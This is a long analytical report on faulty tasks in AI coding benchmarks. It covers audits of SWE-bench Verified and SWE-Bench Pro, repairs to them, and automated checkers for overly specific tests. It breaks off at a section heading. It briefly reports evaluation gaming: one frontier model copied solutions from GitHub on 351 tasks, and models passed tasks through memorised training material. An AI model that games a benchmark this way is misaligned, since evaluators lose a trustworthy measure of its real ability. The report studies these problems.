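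Some disagreements come from the instructions rather than the annotators. OpenAI barred external links from the start, but clarified only later that annotators should treat pictures embedded in an issue as visible. In matplotlib-25859, a user asks what the arguments `False, 1` do in code shown in an embedded picture. The Zhejiang researchers count the issue as underspecified because a model can't open the link to the picture. Under OpenAI's clarified rule, the annotators could call it clear, but a solver that receives only text can't see the code.

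### The effect on scores

GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified using Agentless, a program that has the model find the code to change and then write the repair. The score may have risen because the annotators removed tasks that no solver could pass. SWE-bench Verified also has a larger share of short tasks, which would raise the score even if every discarded task had been fair.

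OpenAI separated the two effects by comparing scores within each difficulty band. Suppose a band contains 100 tasks, 40 of them impossible, and a model resolves 18. Removing the impossible tasks raises the score within that band from 18% to 30%. If OpenAI had only replaced long tasks with short ones, the score within each band would stay the same. Scores within bands do appear to stay the same on SWE-bench Lite, an older subset that its creators selected to be easier. On SWE-bench Verified, the average score of the programs OpenAI tested rose within the bands, most clearly in the two bands with the shortest tasks, which contain most of the tasks.

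The comparison depends on annotators having estimated how long each task would take if the issue were already clear. A simple task with a badly underspecified description therefore still counts as short, and removing it raises the score for short tasks.

This is good evidence that part of the increase comes from removing unfair tasks, but it doesn't show how large that part is. The bands are wide, so the review may still have removed larger and harder changes more often within each one. The time estimates are also rough. Brand and Denain report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers do four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, but these times suggest that some tasks are in the wrong band.

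The overall scores also suggest that many of the discarded tasks could be solved. GPT-4o resolved 16% of SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. At the higher rate, the 31.7% of tasks that survived would account for only about 10.5 of the 16 percentage points. The other 5.5 points must have come from discarded tasks, so GPT-4o resolved about 8% of them. This is approximate, because the 16% covers all of SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified leaves out a few of the surviving tasks.

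Some of the discarded tasks that GPT-4o resolved were probably sound, since OpenAI calls the filter "overzealous". For others, GPT-4o may have guessed what the tests required or learned it in training. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen material from these public projects.

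## How many faulty tasks survived the screening?

At least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, according to an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. Other estimates range from 5% to 23% of the benchmark. The highest comes from Aggarwal and Hu, who used language models to judge the tasks. The researchers examined different tasks and counted different faults, which explains much of the disagreement but not all.

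### The 2026 audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, twice as many as in 2024. Whenever an engineer reported a fault, another team checked it.

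The reviewers found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5% of the 138), the tests are too narrow and enforce unstated details. In another 26 (18.8%), they are too wide and check functionality that nobody asked for. The other seven (5.1%) have different faults. OpenAI's post gives only the percentages. The counts of 49 and 26 come from Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with OpenAI's Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins.

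OpenAI describes the 59.4% in two ways. The post first gives it as the share of audited tasks whose tests reject functionally correct fixes, and later as the share with serious faults in "test design and/or problem description" that make the task extremely difficult or impossible for anyone. The later wording is broader, since a task can have a bad description without having a bad test. Only the tasks with narrow or wide tests clearly fit the earlier wording, and there are 75 of them, or 54.3% of the 138 audited. The difference is small, but 75 is the safer count of tasks whose tests reject correct fixes.

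"Extremely difficult or impossible" is too strong for many of these tasks. If no solver could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Anthropic has since reported 93.9% for its model Mythos, which must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 to reach that score. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the benchmark's material in training. A solver can pass an unfair task if it knows or guesses what the tests require.

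### Why 16% is a floor

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. Unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so faulty tasks were bound to be more common among these 138 than among the other 362. It would therefore be wrong to apply the rate to the whole benchmark and conclude that about 300 tasks are faulty.

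Some of those 362 tasks are faulty too, though. A solver can pass an overly specific test by happening to make the same choice as the project's developers. Aggarwal and Hu give examples from tasks that nearly all the top agents solve. Some of the tests require a list order, an exact error message or an array shape that the issue doesn't specify. Most agents choose what the tests expect, but a different and equally correct choice would fail. OpenAI would usually miss such faults, because it examined only tasks that o3 struggled to solve.

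The method is even less suited to finding tests that are too weak, because a model can pass them with an incomplete fix, so they tend to make a task look easy. If the reviewers judged the tasks correctly, the 16.4% is therefore a minimum for the share of tasks that are unfair to the solver. It gives little information about how many tasks have tests that accept wrong fixes.

### Epoch AI's lower estimate

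In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of five top submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. Applying the same rate to all 85 gives about 30 faulty tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. They then also applied it to the tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, which raised the estimate to 10%.

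The 10% figure assumes that every task solved by three or more submissions is sound. OpenAI's 16.4% also leaves out the easier tasks, so this assumption doesn't explain the gap between the two figures. At a fault rate of 35%, an estimate of 50 faulty tasks implies a pool of about 143, close to OpenAI's 138. The two groups therefore counted faults among a similar number of difficult tasks, and OpenAI found a much higher rate.

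Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If the 40 inspected tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from about 22% to 51%, which excludes 59.4%. Leniency is also an unlikely explanation, because Brand and Denain deliberately judged the tasks strictly to get an upper bound. They even counted one task as faulty because its issue mentions negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes, though many developers would expect a good fix to handle both. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's larger team noticed more faults.

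Brand and Denain also argued that the error rate should be low because the projects' maintainers had approved every pull request. But a maintainer who merges a pull request is approving that fix and its tests for use in the project, which is weak evidence that another correct fix would pass the tests.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page describing its own runs of the benchmark, is now labelled "Flawed" but still repeats the estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, for example when a test needs network access. These tasks shouldn't be added to the estimate, because the faults are in the software environment and at least 11 of the 16 are solvable elsewhere.

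### Mismatched issues and pull requests

Wang and colleagues examined all 500 tasks, so their figure of 13.6% is not extrapolated from a sample. They checked whether each pull request solved exactly the problem in its issue, and whether the issue fully described what the pull request did. For each task, they read the issue and its discussion, the pull request with its review comments and code changes, and links to related work. They labelled each mismatch and grouped the labels into patterns. A second researcher reviewed the result, and a third helped settle disagreements.

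They found 68 mismatched tasks. Some show more than one pattern, so the counts below add up to 74.

| Pattern | Tasks | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Defective pull request | 30 | The reference fix is incomplete or introduces a new bug, so the project needed another fix later |
| Scope creep | 22 | The pull request does more than the issue asks |
| Incomplete specification | 18 | People added to the request or changed it in the later discussion |
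| Follow-up pull request | 3 | The pull request completes or repairs an earlier one |
| Unspecified literal | 1 | The tests require an exact value that the issue doesn't give |

The most common pattern often differs from the problem OpenAI was looking for. In sympy-13852, the pull request fixes the reported bug but causes random test failures that the developers had to fix later. The tests in such a task may reject a correct fix if they treat buggy behaviour as correct, or accept an incomplete one if they check only part of the repair. A follow-up pull request can also help the solver. In django-12125, an earlier pull request had already fixed part of the problem, so the solver starts with some of the work done.

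Scope creep, incomplete specification and unspecified literals are more likely to make a correct fix fail. Together they affect at most 41 tasks, about 8% of the benchmark. The overall figures of 13.6% and 16.4% are partly based on different things, so their similarity is not evidence that either is correct.

The biggest discrepancy concerns narrow tests. OpenAI found 49 tasks with tests that enforce unstated details, while Wang and colleagues found a single unspecified literal, the error message in astropy-13033. Their category covers exact values such as messages, so it excludes function names like `get_annotation` in pylint-4551. But their count is almost certainly too low, because the category should include django-16667, where the test requires the string `"0-0-0"` and the issue never mentions it.

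Their standard for incomplete specifications is also demanding. They count an issue only if a maintainer asked the reporter for missing information or the discussion changed the request. They chose this rule because it is more objective than asking a reader whether an issue seems vague. However, maintainers know the project, so they may not need to ask about something that would puzzle an outsider.

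Agents solve the mismatched tasks less often. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, 14 (41.2%) are mismatched, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Leaving out all 68 mismatched tasks raises the agents' scores by 2.77 percentage points on average. Since these tasks make up 13.6% of the benchmark, the average agent's solve rate is about 20 percentage points lower on them than on the others (2.77 ÷ 0.136). Wang and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. Pull requests that fix several bugs or need later repairs may simply involve harder problems.

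After this manual study, Wang and colleagues built the program PAIChecker to find the same mismatches in other benchmarks. One of its language-model agents compares the issue with its later discussion, another compares the request with the pull request's stated purpose and tests, and a third searches GitHub for earlier and later pull requests on the same issue. A coordinator then removes labels that the evidence doesn't support and can report mismatches outside the five patterns. A final agent checks the remaining labels against the code. On SWE-Gym, the best version agreed with human labels in 92% of tasks on whether there was a mismatch.

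| | Tasks examined | Faults counted | Faulty tasks found | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | Faulty tests or descriptions | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five top submissions all failed | Unclear descriptions or restrictive tests | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| Wang and colleagues | All 500 | Mismatches between issue and pull request | 68 | 13.6% |

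OpenAI's figure is the best minimum estimate of the number of unfair tasks, because OpenAI used the most reviewers per task and had every reported fault checked again. Adding Wang and colleagues' list gives 82 to 150 problematic tasks, or 16–30% of the benchmark, depending on how much the lists overlap.

### Why three annotators missed the faults

The 2024 annotators had clear instructions to look for unstated names and messages, but still passed dozens of tasks with narrow tests. Their review removed about 1,160 tasks and passed about 540. If 16.4% of those 540 are faulty, the review missed about 88 faulty tasks. That would be 7% of all the faulty tasks if every removed task was faulty, or 13% if only half were.

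Three annotators who made errors independently would produce these results if each missed between 41% and 51% of the faults. More likely, the annotators tended to miss the same faults, since *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports errors even in labels that all of them agreed on.

Some faults were hard to see from the material that annotators had. OpenAI told them not to read the discussion below the issue, where people sometimes changed the request. Nor did it ask them to search for later pull requests, which is how Wang and colleagues found defective ones. There is some evidence that this mattered. Wang and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Gym and SWE-bench Multilingual, two datasets that hadn't gone through OpenAI's screening:

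| Pattern | SWE-Gym | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified literal | 15.9% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Scope creep | 17.6% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Incomplete specification | 14.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Defective pull request | 6.2% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Faults that readers can find by comparing the issue with the tests are rarer in SWE-bench Verified than elsewhere, but defective pull requests are about as common. We would expect this if annotators mainly caught the faults they could see. However, the datasets cover different projects and the 0.2% is probably too low, so the comparison can't show exactly how many faults the screening removed.

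Sympy-18199 survived the screening even though annotators had access to the information they needed to spot its fault. They had instructions to open the pull request, and its description lists all three issues that it fixes. An annotator still had to notice that two of those issues were missing from the task.

More reviewers would probably have helped. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of missing a subtle fault, three reviewers will all miss it 34% of the time, and six will all miss it 12% of the time. Glaese told Latent Space that three reviews per task had been necessary and that "maybe we should have done more". Reviewers probably also missed faults because unfamiliar code is difficult to judge. After their own labelling effort, Oliva and colleagues concluded that large-scale labelling is impractical without developers who actively contribute to each project.

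Annotators may also have noticed some of the faults and accepted them, giving a narrow test a rating of 1 because they thought it would reject only unusual fixes. OpenAI's audit post doesn't include the 2024 ratings of the 82 tasks, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

Watkins gave another explanation in the interview, which is that a fault is much easier to find when you can compare the tests with a strong agent's best attempt. In pylint-4551, the reference fix adds `get_annotation` and the test imports it, so nothing looks wrong if you read only those two. The problem becomes obvious when another fix draws the correct diagram but fails with an `ImportError`. In August 2024 the best agents resolved only 20% of SWE-bench, so even if OpenAI had given annotators the agents' attempts, few would have been good.

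This is plausible, and OpenAI similarly wrote in July 2026 that better models had made faults easier to detect. But nobody measured the effect in the February audit, and Watkins believed, but wasn't certain, that the reviewers could see the models' solutions. Each task also had more reviewers than it had annotators in 2024, and the reviewers worked on tasks that a strong model had struggled with. Knowing that the model had struggled could have helped them find real faults, or made them too willing to blame the tests.

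The idea that the reference fix misled annotators is more speculative. After you have seen one solution, its names and return values can seem like the natural choices, and others become harder to imagine. Aggarwal and Hu tested something similar with their language-model judges. Showing the judges the reference fix changed 5 of 138 verdicts, while rerunning the original prompt changed 6. So the fix had no measurable effect on the models' accuracy, though people may react differently. A direct test would have some annotators rate each task before seeing the fix and others afterwards.

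### OpenAI drops the benchmark

In 2024, OpenAI said its strict screening gave it "high confidence" that the remaining tasks were feasible. In February 2026, it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were the faulty tests and contamination, since all the frontier models it tested had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training. Glaese said that once scores reached about 80%, further gains partly reflected how well an agent could guess a function's name.

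Not everyone agreed that the benchmark had reached its limit. Latent Space reports that the creators of SWE-bench put the highest meaningful score at 87–95%, which would leave 5–13% of the tasks out of reach. Watkins thought it quite possible that models had already reached the limit for a solver with no prior exposure, but said the limit was hard to state.

OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro until better benchmarks were available. Watkins described its tasks as larger, harder and more varied, with several programming languages and more room for scores to rise. OpenAI had also found much less contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete reference fix word for word. In its February post, OpenAI acknowledged that SWE-Bench Pro was "not perfect", but gave no evidence on whether its tests were any fairer.

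## Did written-out requirements in SWE-Bench Pro solve the problem?

OpenAI's annotators removed tasks with underspecified issues. When the data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro, it tried to supply the missing information instead. Its annotators rewrote each description, listed what a solution must do, and named the functions and classes that the hidden tests call. These additions helped, but later audits suggest that about a fifth to a quarter of the public tasks still had tests that didn't match their descriptions.

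### What SWE-Bench Pro added

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder and more realistic than SWE-bench Verified. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them public. They left out very small changes, and the average reference fix changes 107 lines across four files. With changes this large, the issue text alone would leave a solver even more to guess.

Some tasks had no usable issue. Deng and colleagues started from pairs of consecutive commits, and a commit's message can be very short. One message is "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", with no further description. The annotators wrote a full bug report for it, with steps to reproduce the failure and the behaviour the user expects.

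Each finished description contains a problem statement, which resembles an ordinary GitHub issue, and a list of requirements. The annotators based the requirements on the hidden tests, so if a test checks for an exact log message, the requirements include that message. If the change adds or alters public functions or classes, an interface section lists their names, locations, inputs and outputs. The annotators tried to expand B(P), the behaviour the description requires, to include everything in B(T), the behaviour the tests check.

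The paper prints one specification in full, from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to give every book its own web page. Open Library's BookWorm component looks up book data and stages it, or holds it ready for import.

| Part of the description | Some of what the solver reads |
|---|---|
| Problem statement | BookWorm relies on Amazon and ISBNdb and often lacks good data for books that have only a 13-digit ISBN. Add Google Books as a fallback. |
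| Requirements (three of eight) | Add `"google_books"` to `STAGED_SOURCES` in `openlibrary/core/imports.py`. Use the fallback only if the request sets both `high_priority=true` and `stage_import=true`. If Google Books returns several results for one ISBN, log a warning and stage nothing. |
| Interface (one of eight entries) | `fetch_google_book`, in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`, takes a 13-digit ISBN and returns Google's raw response, or `None` if the request fails. |

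The rule about the two request settings shows why the additions were necessary. According to the problem statement, BookWorm should try Google Books whenever an Amazon lookup fails, so a solver who read only that could reasonably do so for every request. The solver would also have to guess the name `fetch_google_book`.

Deng and colleagues measured how much the additions matter by giving two models only the problem statement. GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false rejections, because without the additions a model can choose a design that the tests don't accept. False rejections must account for some of the drop, but the requirements also make the work easier by pointing to the files that need changes and listing cases that a solver might otherwise overlook. The experiment can't separate the two effects,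 because nobody checked how many of the failed fixes were correct.

The result also conflicts with the paper's statement that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone. Both models lost about two thirds of their passes when given only the problem statement.

The annotators also checked the tests and dropped any that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. If no tests remained, they dropped the task. According to the conference summary of *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional engineer reviewed every problem and confirmed that it was solvable. Deng and colleagues still acknowledged that the remaining tests might reject some correct solutions.

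### Early objections

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on LessWrong the next day, describes an audit of 100 random tasks, based partly on analysis by Anthropic's model Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one NodeBB task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

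The audit also found a test that requires a bug. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has an operator that should return true when a value is *not* in a list. The developers had accidentally made it return true when the value is in the list, and the tests they wrote at the time expected this behavior. For the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, the hidden test expects false, so a correct implementation fails. Added requirements could make this task fair only if they specified the incorrect behavior.

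A commenter who had audited the whole public set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

### OpenAI's audit

Scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, like its earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter checked each task's description and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 as potentially broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways.

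In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the project's code and a working software environment. They could run the tests and examine how models had failed. After several independent investigations of a task, a researcher read the summaries and decided whether the task was broken. The review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They judged it from the description, the tests and the reference fix before reading the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI combined the two results and estimated that about 30% of tasks are broken.

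The audit sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and low-coverage tests. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

Low test coverage doesn't make a correct fix fail, so the 30% overstates how many tasks are unfair to the solver. Low coverage was the problem given for 4.1% of tasks in the agents' review, and it was the engineers' most common label for 9.4%. Without those tasks, the share of the benchmark flagged is about 23% in the agents' review and 25% in the engineers'. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on how many tasks are unfair, and most of the gap between 200 and 249 flagged tasks comes from low coverage. This calculation is approximate because some tasks have several faults.

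OpenAI also reports a 74% overlap between the two reviews. This figure concerns the *categories* that the agents had assigned, so it measures agreement about what was wrong with a task rather than whether anything was wrong. On the latter, OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* instead presents the 74% as the share of cases on which people and agents agreed.

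The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have led them to expect faults. But nobody reviewed the remaining 445 tasks as closely, so some faults there probably went unnoticed.

OpenAI's worked example is a task in which the added detail was wrong. The solver has to write table-of-contents entries as text, and the description specifies the format down to individual spaces. Its examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two, so a solver who follows the description exactly will fail. A vague description would at least have given the solver a reason to check how the existing code formats these entries.

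Aggarwal and Hu also found more overspecified tests in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, 35% compared with 23%, even though they counted the added requirements and interfaces as part of the specification. The code changes in SWE-Bench Pro are much larger, so the higher share doesn't show that the additions made matters worse. Without them, the share would surely be higher still.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in the same post. It called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, but named no replacement. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June for a benchmark from Datacurve, a company that has also audited SWE-Bench Pro.

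In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its finding "but not the per-task labels". He wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail with the audit results, the unstated requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

The objection is strong. OpenAI published the individual labels from its 2024 screening, so other researchers could check them. Researchers outside OpenAI can't check the labels from the July audit or recalculate a model's score with the broken tasks excluded, which is what a reader of the leaderboard would most want to know.

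### Repairing the tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presented a repaired version of the public tasks in October. Most of the team works at Scale AI, and Da also co-led the original benchmark.

After two rounds of repairs, the tasks went through two checks for remaining faults. In the first, a language-model agent compared each task's description with its tests and reference fix, and a person reviewed the results. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the fault of the solver or the task. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first check had missed.

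Those 39 tasks give some support to Watkins's view that a strong agent's attempts make faults easier to notice, though engineers later rejected some of the flags.

The two searches flagged 200 tasks in total, coincidentally the same number that OpenAI's agents had judged broken. Dan and colleagues hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours deciding whether each reported fault was real and what to do about it. Their rule was that if a hidden test checks behaviour that the reference fix adds, the description must state that behaviour, but not how the fix implements it.

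One example is a task from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security vulnerabilities. The solver has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name the scanner can't read from the usual place, and requires the scanner to report it as `Sample`. The reference fix takes the directory's name and removes the ending `.app`, but the original description never mentioned that step. Two of the agents reported `Sample.app`, a reasonable reading of their instructions. Every attempt on the original task failed.

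The engineers added that the scanner should fall back to the directory's name without the `.app` extension, and that fields the scanner can't read must be empty. All five systems that Dan and colleagues then tested passed. The additions specify the output but leave open where and how to write the code.

Dan and colleagues usually discarded a task if its tests needed fixing. They didn't loosen tests to fit the descriptions, or rewrite descriptions to match tests that were wrong. In one task from the webclients project, for example, the interface section declares that a function takes an `Element`, but the test passes it a `Document`. They also discarded tasks whose tests check how the reference fix is written, because a description that covered this would give the solution away.

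A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, tried to solve each task from its revised description alone. The revision stayed only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than SWE-bench's double test run, which tries only the reference fix. One success shows that a competent reader can pass, but other correct fixes may still fail. If a test rejects 30% of correct fixes, a single correct attempt will still pass 70% of the time.

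After a final review of the whole benchmark, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. They counted each task once, under its main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away details of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
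| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them had unfair descriptions. More than half of the repairs were to the grading software, and many of these simply stop it from running project tests that don't affect the grade.

Unstated requirements affected 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark. Adding the 15 contradictions brings the share to 21%, close to the 23–25% that OpenAI's audit implies. Without OpenAI's labels, nobody can check whether the two teams found the same tasks.

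These 141 tasks are the most direct evidence that written-out requirements did not fully solve the problem. In 2025, annotators read the tests and tried to write down everything a solver would need, but they left something out in about one task in five. Most omissions were small, such as an exact value, a message, the order of a list or the inputs of a function.

The 19% may slightly overestimate the share of unfair tasks. Of the 119 repairs, 94 came from the final review, mostly in tasks that neither search had flagged. Some of those additions may have guarded against failures that no reasonable solver would have encountered.

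### What a score of 99.4% shows

The best system on the repaired benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in the agent program Claude Code, resolves 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%). Every task was solved by at least one of the systems that Dan and colleagues tested, so none is impossible.

The two scores alone don't show that flaws in the original benchmark caused most of the failures on it. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 144 failures. If all 89 discarded tasks were among those failures, 55 would remain, and the score on the other 642 tasks would be 91.4%. Better models, clearer descriptions and corrected grading software could each account for part of the rise beyond that. The older score may also have been too high, since one frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks.

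Some of the rise is unrelated to specifications. In 44 runs on the original tasks, an agent edited a data file that the hidden tests also change, so the grading software couldn't install the tests. After the repair, the same edits no longer caused a failure.

Results on individual tasks are more informative. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Every system they had run on the original versions failed the same 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those. Claude Opus 5 attempted both versions, so a better model can't explain the whole change. This is good evidence that missing information caused most of the 18 failures, though 18 tasks are a small part of the benchmark.

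Models may also score highly because they remember the fixes from training. The public projects and their fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking internet access during the test can't remove what a model has already learned. But memory is an unlikely explanation for these 15 tasks. A model that remembered the Vuls fix well enough to use it should have removed `.app` before anyone added the instruction.

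The 99.4% also doesn't mean that agents can resolve almost any issue a user might file. Deng and colleagues said the original benchmark tests whether a model can implement a change described in significant detail, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) similarly treats working from an original issue and working from a curated specification as different conditions. The repairs moved the benchmark further towards curated specifications.

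Frontier systems now score so close to the maximum that they differ by only a few tasks. Dan and colleagues therefore selected 51 harder tasks, on which systems score between 52.9% and 98.0%. Even on these tasks, the top four systems' scores are too close to rank them.

### When a description gives too much away

A correct fix can fail if the description omits something the tests check, but including too much spares the solver the work that the benchmark was meant to measure. This conflict hardly arises in the Vuls task, because removing `.app` from a name takes no skill once the solver knows it is required. It is more serious when the missing information is part of the design.

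The original description of a task from tutanota, an encrypted email application, included an instruction to update the try-catch block (code that intercepts errors) around `aes256Decrypt` in the function `decrypt`. This gives away both the place to edit and the kind of edit to make, and finding that place is often a large part of fixing a bug.

The engineers replaced the sentence with a description of the required behaviour. When the encryption library raises a `CryptoError`, the application must convert it into its own `CryptoError`, and the part that handles login credentials must convert that into a `KeyPermanentlyInvalidatedError`. The solver now has to find where the errors arise and decide how to convert them.

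Even the revised text describes things that someone reading their email would never see. Error names are behaviour to the other parts of the program that receive them, but a user might call them implementation. The engineers' rule therefore depends on who is supposed to observe the behaviour, and the hidden tests effectively determine who that is. If a test calls a function directly, the description has to include the function's name, however internal the function is.

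The engineers often disagreed with the automated search about what counts as revealing the solution. They rejected all the reported faults in 45 tasks, and 26 of those reports claimed that the description revealed the solution, more than claimed any other kind of fault.

Some of the extra detail doesn't make the tests fairer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* calls this "requirements inflation" and reports that the requirements often cover parts of the reference fix that no test checks. The engineers' rule gives a good reason to remove such details, since a solver can pass without them. The rule helps less with details that the tests do check, because removing those would make the tests unfair again.

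Written-out requirements can give the solver much of the developers' design, as the Open Library specification shows. The specification runs to 6,008 characters and contains about 39 names from the code. Its interface section alone lists four functions, two classes and a method for each class. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a newer benchmark that competes with SWE-Bench Pro, reprints the text and labels it "Over-specified".

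Next to it, Snorkel AI shows what it considers a realistic request for the same feature, a 639-character chat message that contains no names from the code. The message is probably closer to how an engineer would ask a colleague for the change. But a solver given only that message would have to invent names for the new functions, and almost any names except the developers' own would fail the original hidden tests.

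## Can software find overly specific tests, and how far do they distort scores?

Language models can find most clear cases of overly specific tests for a few cents per task, but they are less reliable on borderline cases, where human annotators also disagree. Overly specific tests may have a large effect on scores. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that each of 30 leading agents could have resolved 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified if the tests had accepted other correct fixes. They regard these figures as upper bounds.

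### Imitating the human annotators

Oliva and colleagues built SPICE in 2025 after their own labelling effort exhausted the annotators. It uses language models to apply OpenAI's 2024 rubric. One model judges whether the issue text is clear. Its instructions include a checklist of common problems, such as missing context and vague language, drawn from the reasons OpenAI's annotators gave for their ratings of 20 issues. Another model rates the tests, using the reference fix and a condensed map of the codebase. SPICE makes each rating three times and takes the majority.

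Oliva and colleagues compared SPICE with the majority vote of OpenAI's annotators on 110 tasks. With the best model for each job, SPICE agreed with the majority on 87.3% of the issue texts but only 68.5% of the tests. Most issues are clear, so a program that labelled nearly all of them clear could also score well on the issue texts. SPICE labelled 241 of 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified as clear.

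Oliva and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds on SPICE's accuracy because the human labels were unreliable. But when they checked SPICE's labels on 48 tasks, they accepted 93.5% of those for issue text and only 60% of those for tests. SPICE tended to be too strict and sometimes rejected simple, valid tests. When the team disagreed with a test label, SPICE's three explanations usually conflicted with each other, so a user can treat such conflicts as a warning. Oliva and colleagues recommend that a person review the test labels.

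The rubric is also poorly suited to finding overly specific tests, because it rates both too-narrow and too-broad tests on the same scale.

Wang and colleagues compared SPICE with their own program, PAIChecker, on 644 tasks from SWE-Gym. SPICE flagged 143 tasks and PAIChecker flagged 281, but only 78 were on both lists. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 62 tasks on average. The programs look for partly different faults, so the small overlap doesn't mean that either is wrong. For example, only PAIChecker flagged dask-7305, where the reference fix introduces a new bug. Knowing that software flagged a task is therefore of little use unless you also know which faults the software looks for.

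### A narrower question

Aggarwal and Hu look only for hidden tests that would reject some reasonable correct fixes. They rate this fault with a measure called the Spec-Test Coverage Gap.

| Score | What the tests check | Would every reasonable correct fix pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour in the description, almost exactly as written | Yes |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard exception type | Yes |
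| 3 | Observable behaviour, but only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message | No |
| 4 | How the developers wrote the fix, such as a private method or an unstated new name | No |

A fix counts as reasonable if a competent developer could plausibly write it from the issue description and it also handles closely related inputs. A fix that works only for the user's example doesn't count, so a test can reject it without being overly specific.

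This standard is stricter than OpenAI's, which allowed tests to reject "unusual" correct fixes. For example, Aggarwal and Hu's method flags the login-form task django-11790, although OpenAI's annotators all accepted its test.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, act as judges. They receive the specification and the test code, but not the codebase or the reference fix, and they rate only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. For each requirement that the specification leaves open, each judge must describe a reasonable fix that would violate it or explain why none exists. The lower of the two scores is final, so a task is flagged only if both judges give it a 3 or 4.

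Because the judges work without the codebase, the check needs few resources, but they can't look up a convention that would settle a detail. They may therefore flag some tests that a developer on the project would consider fair.

### How often the judges are right

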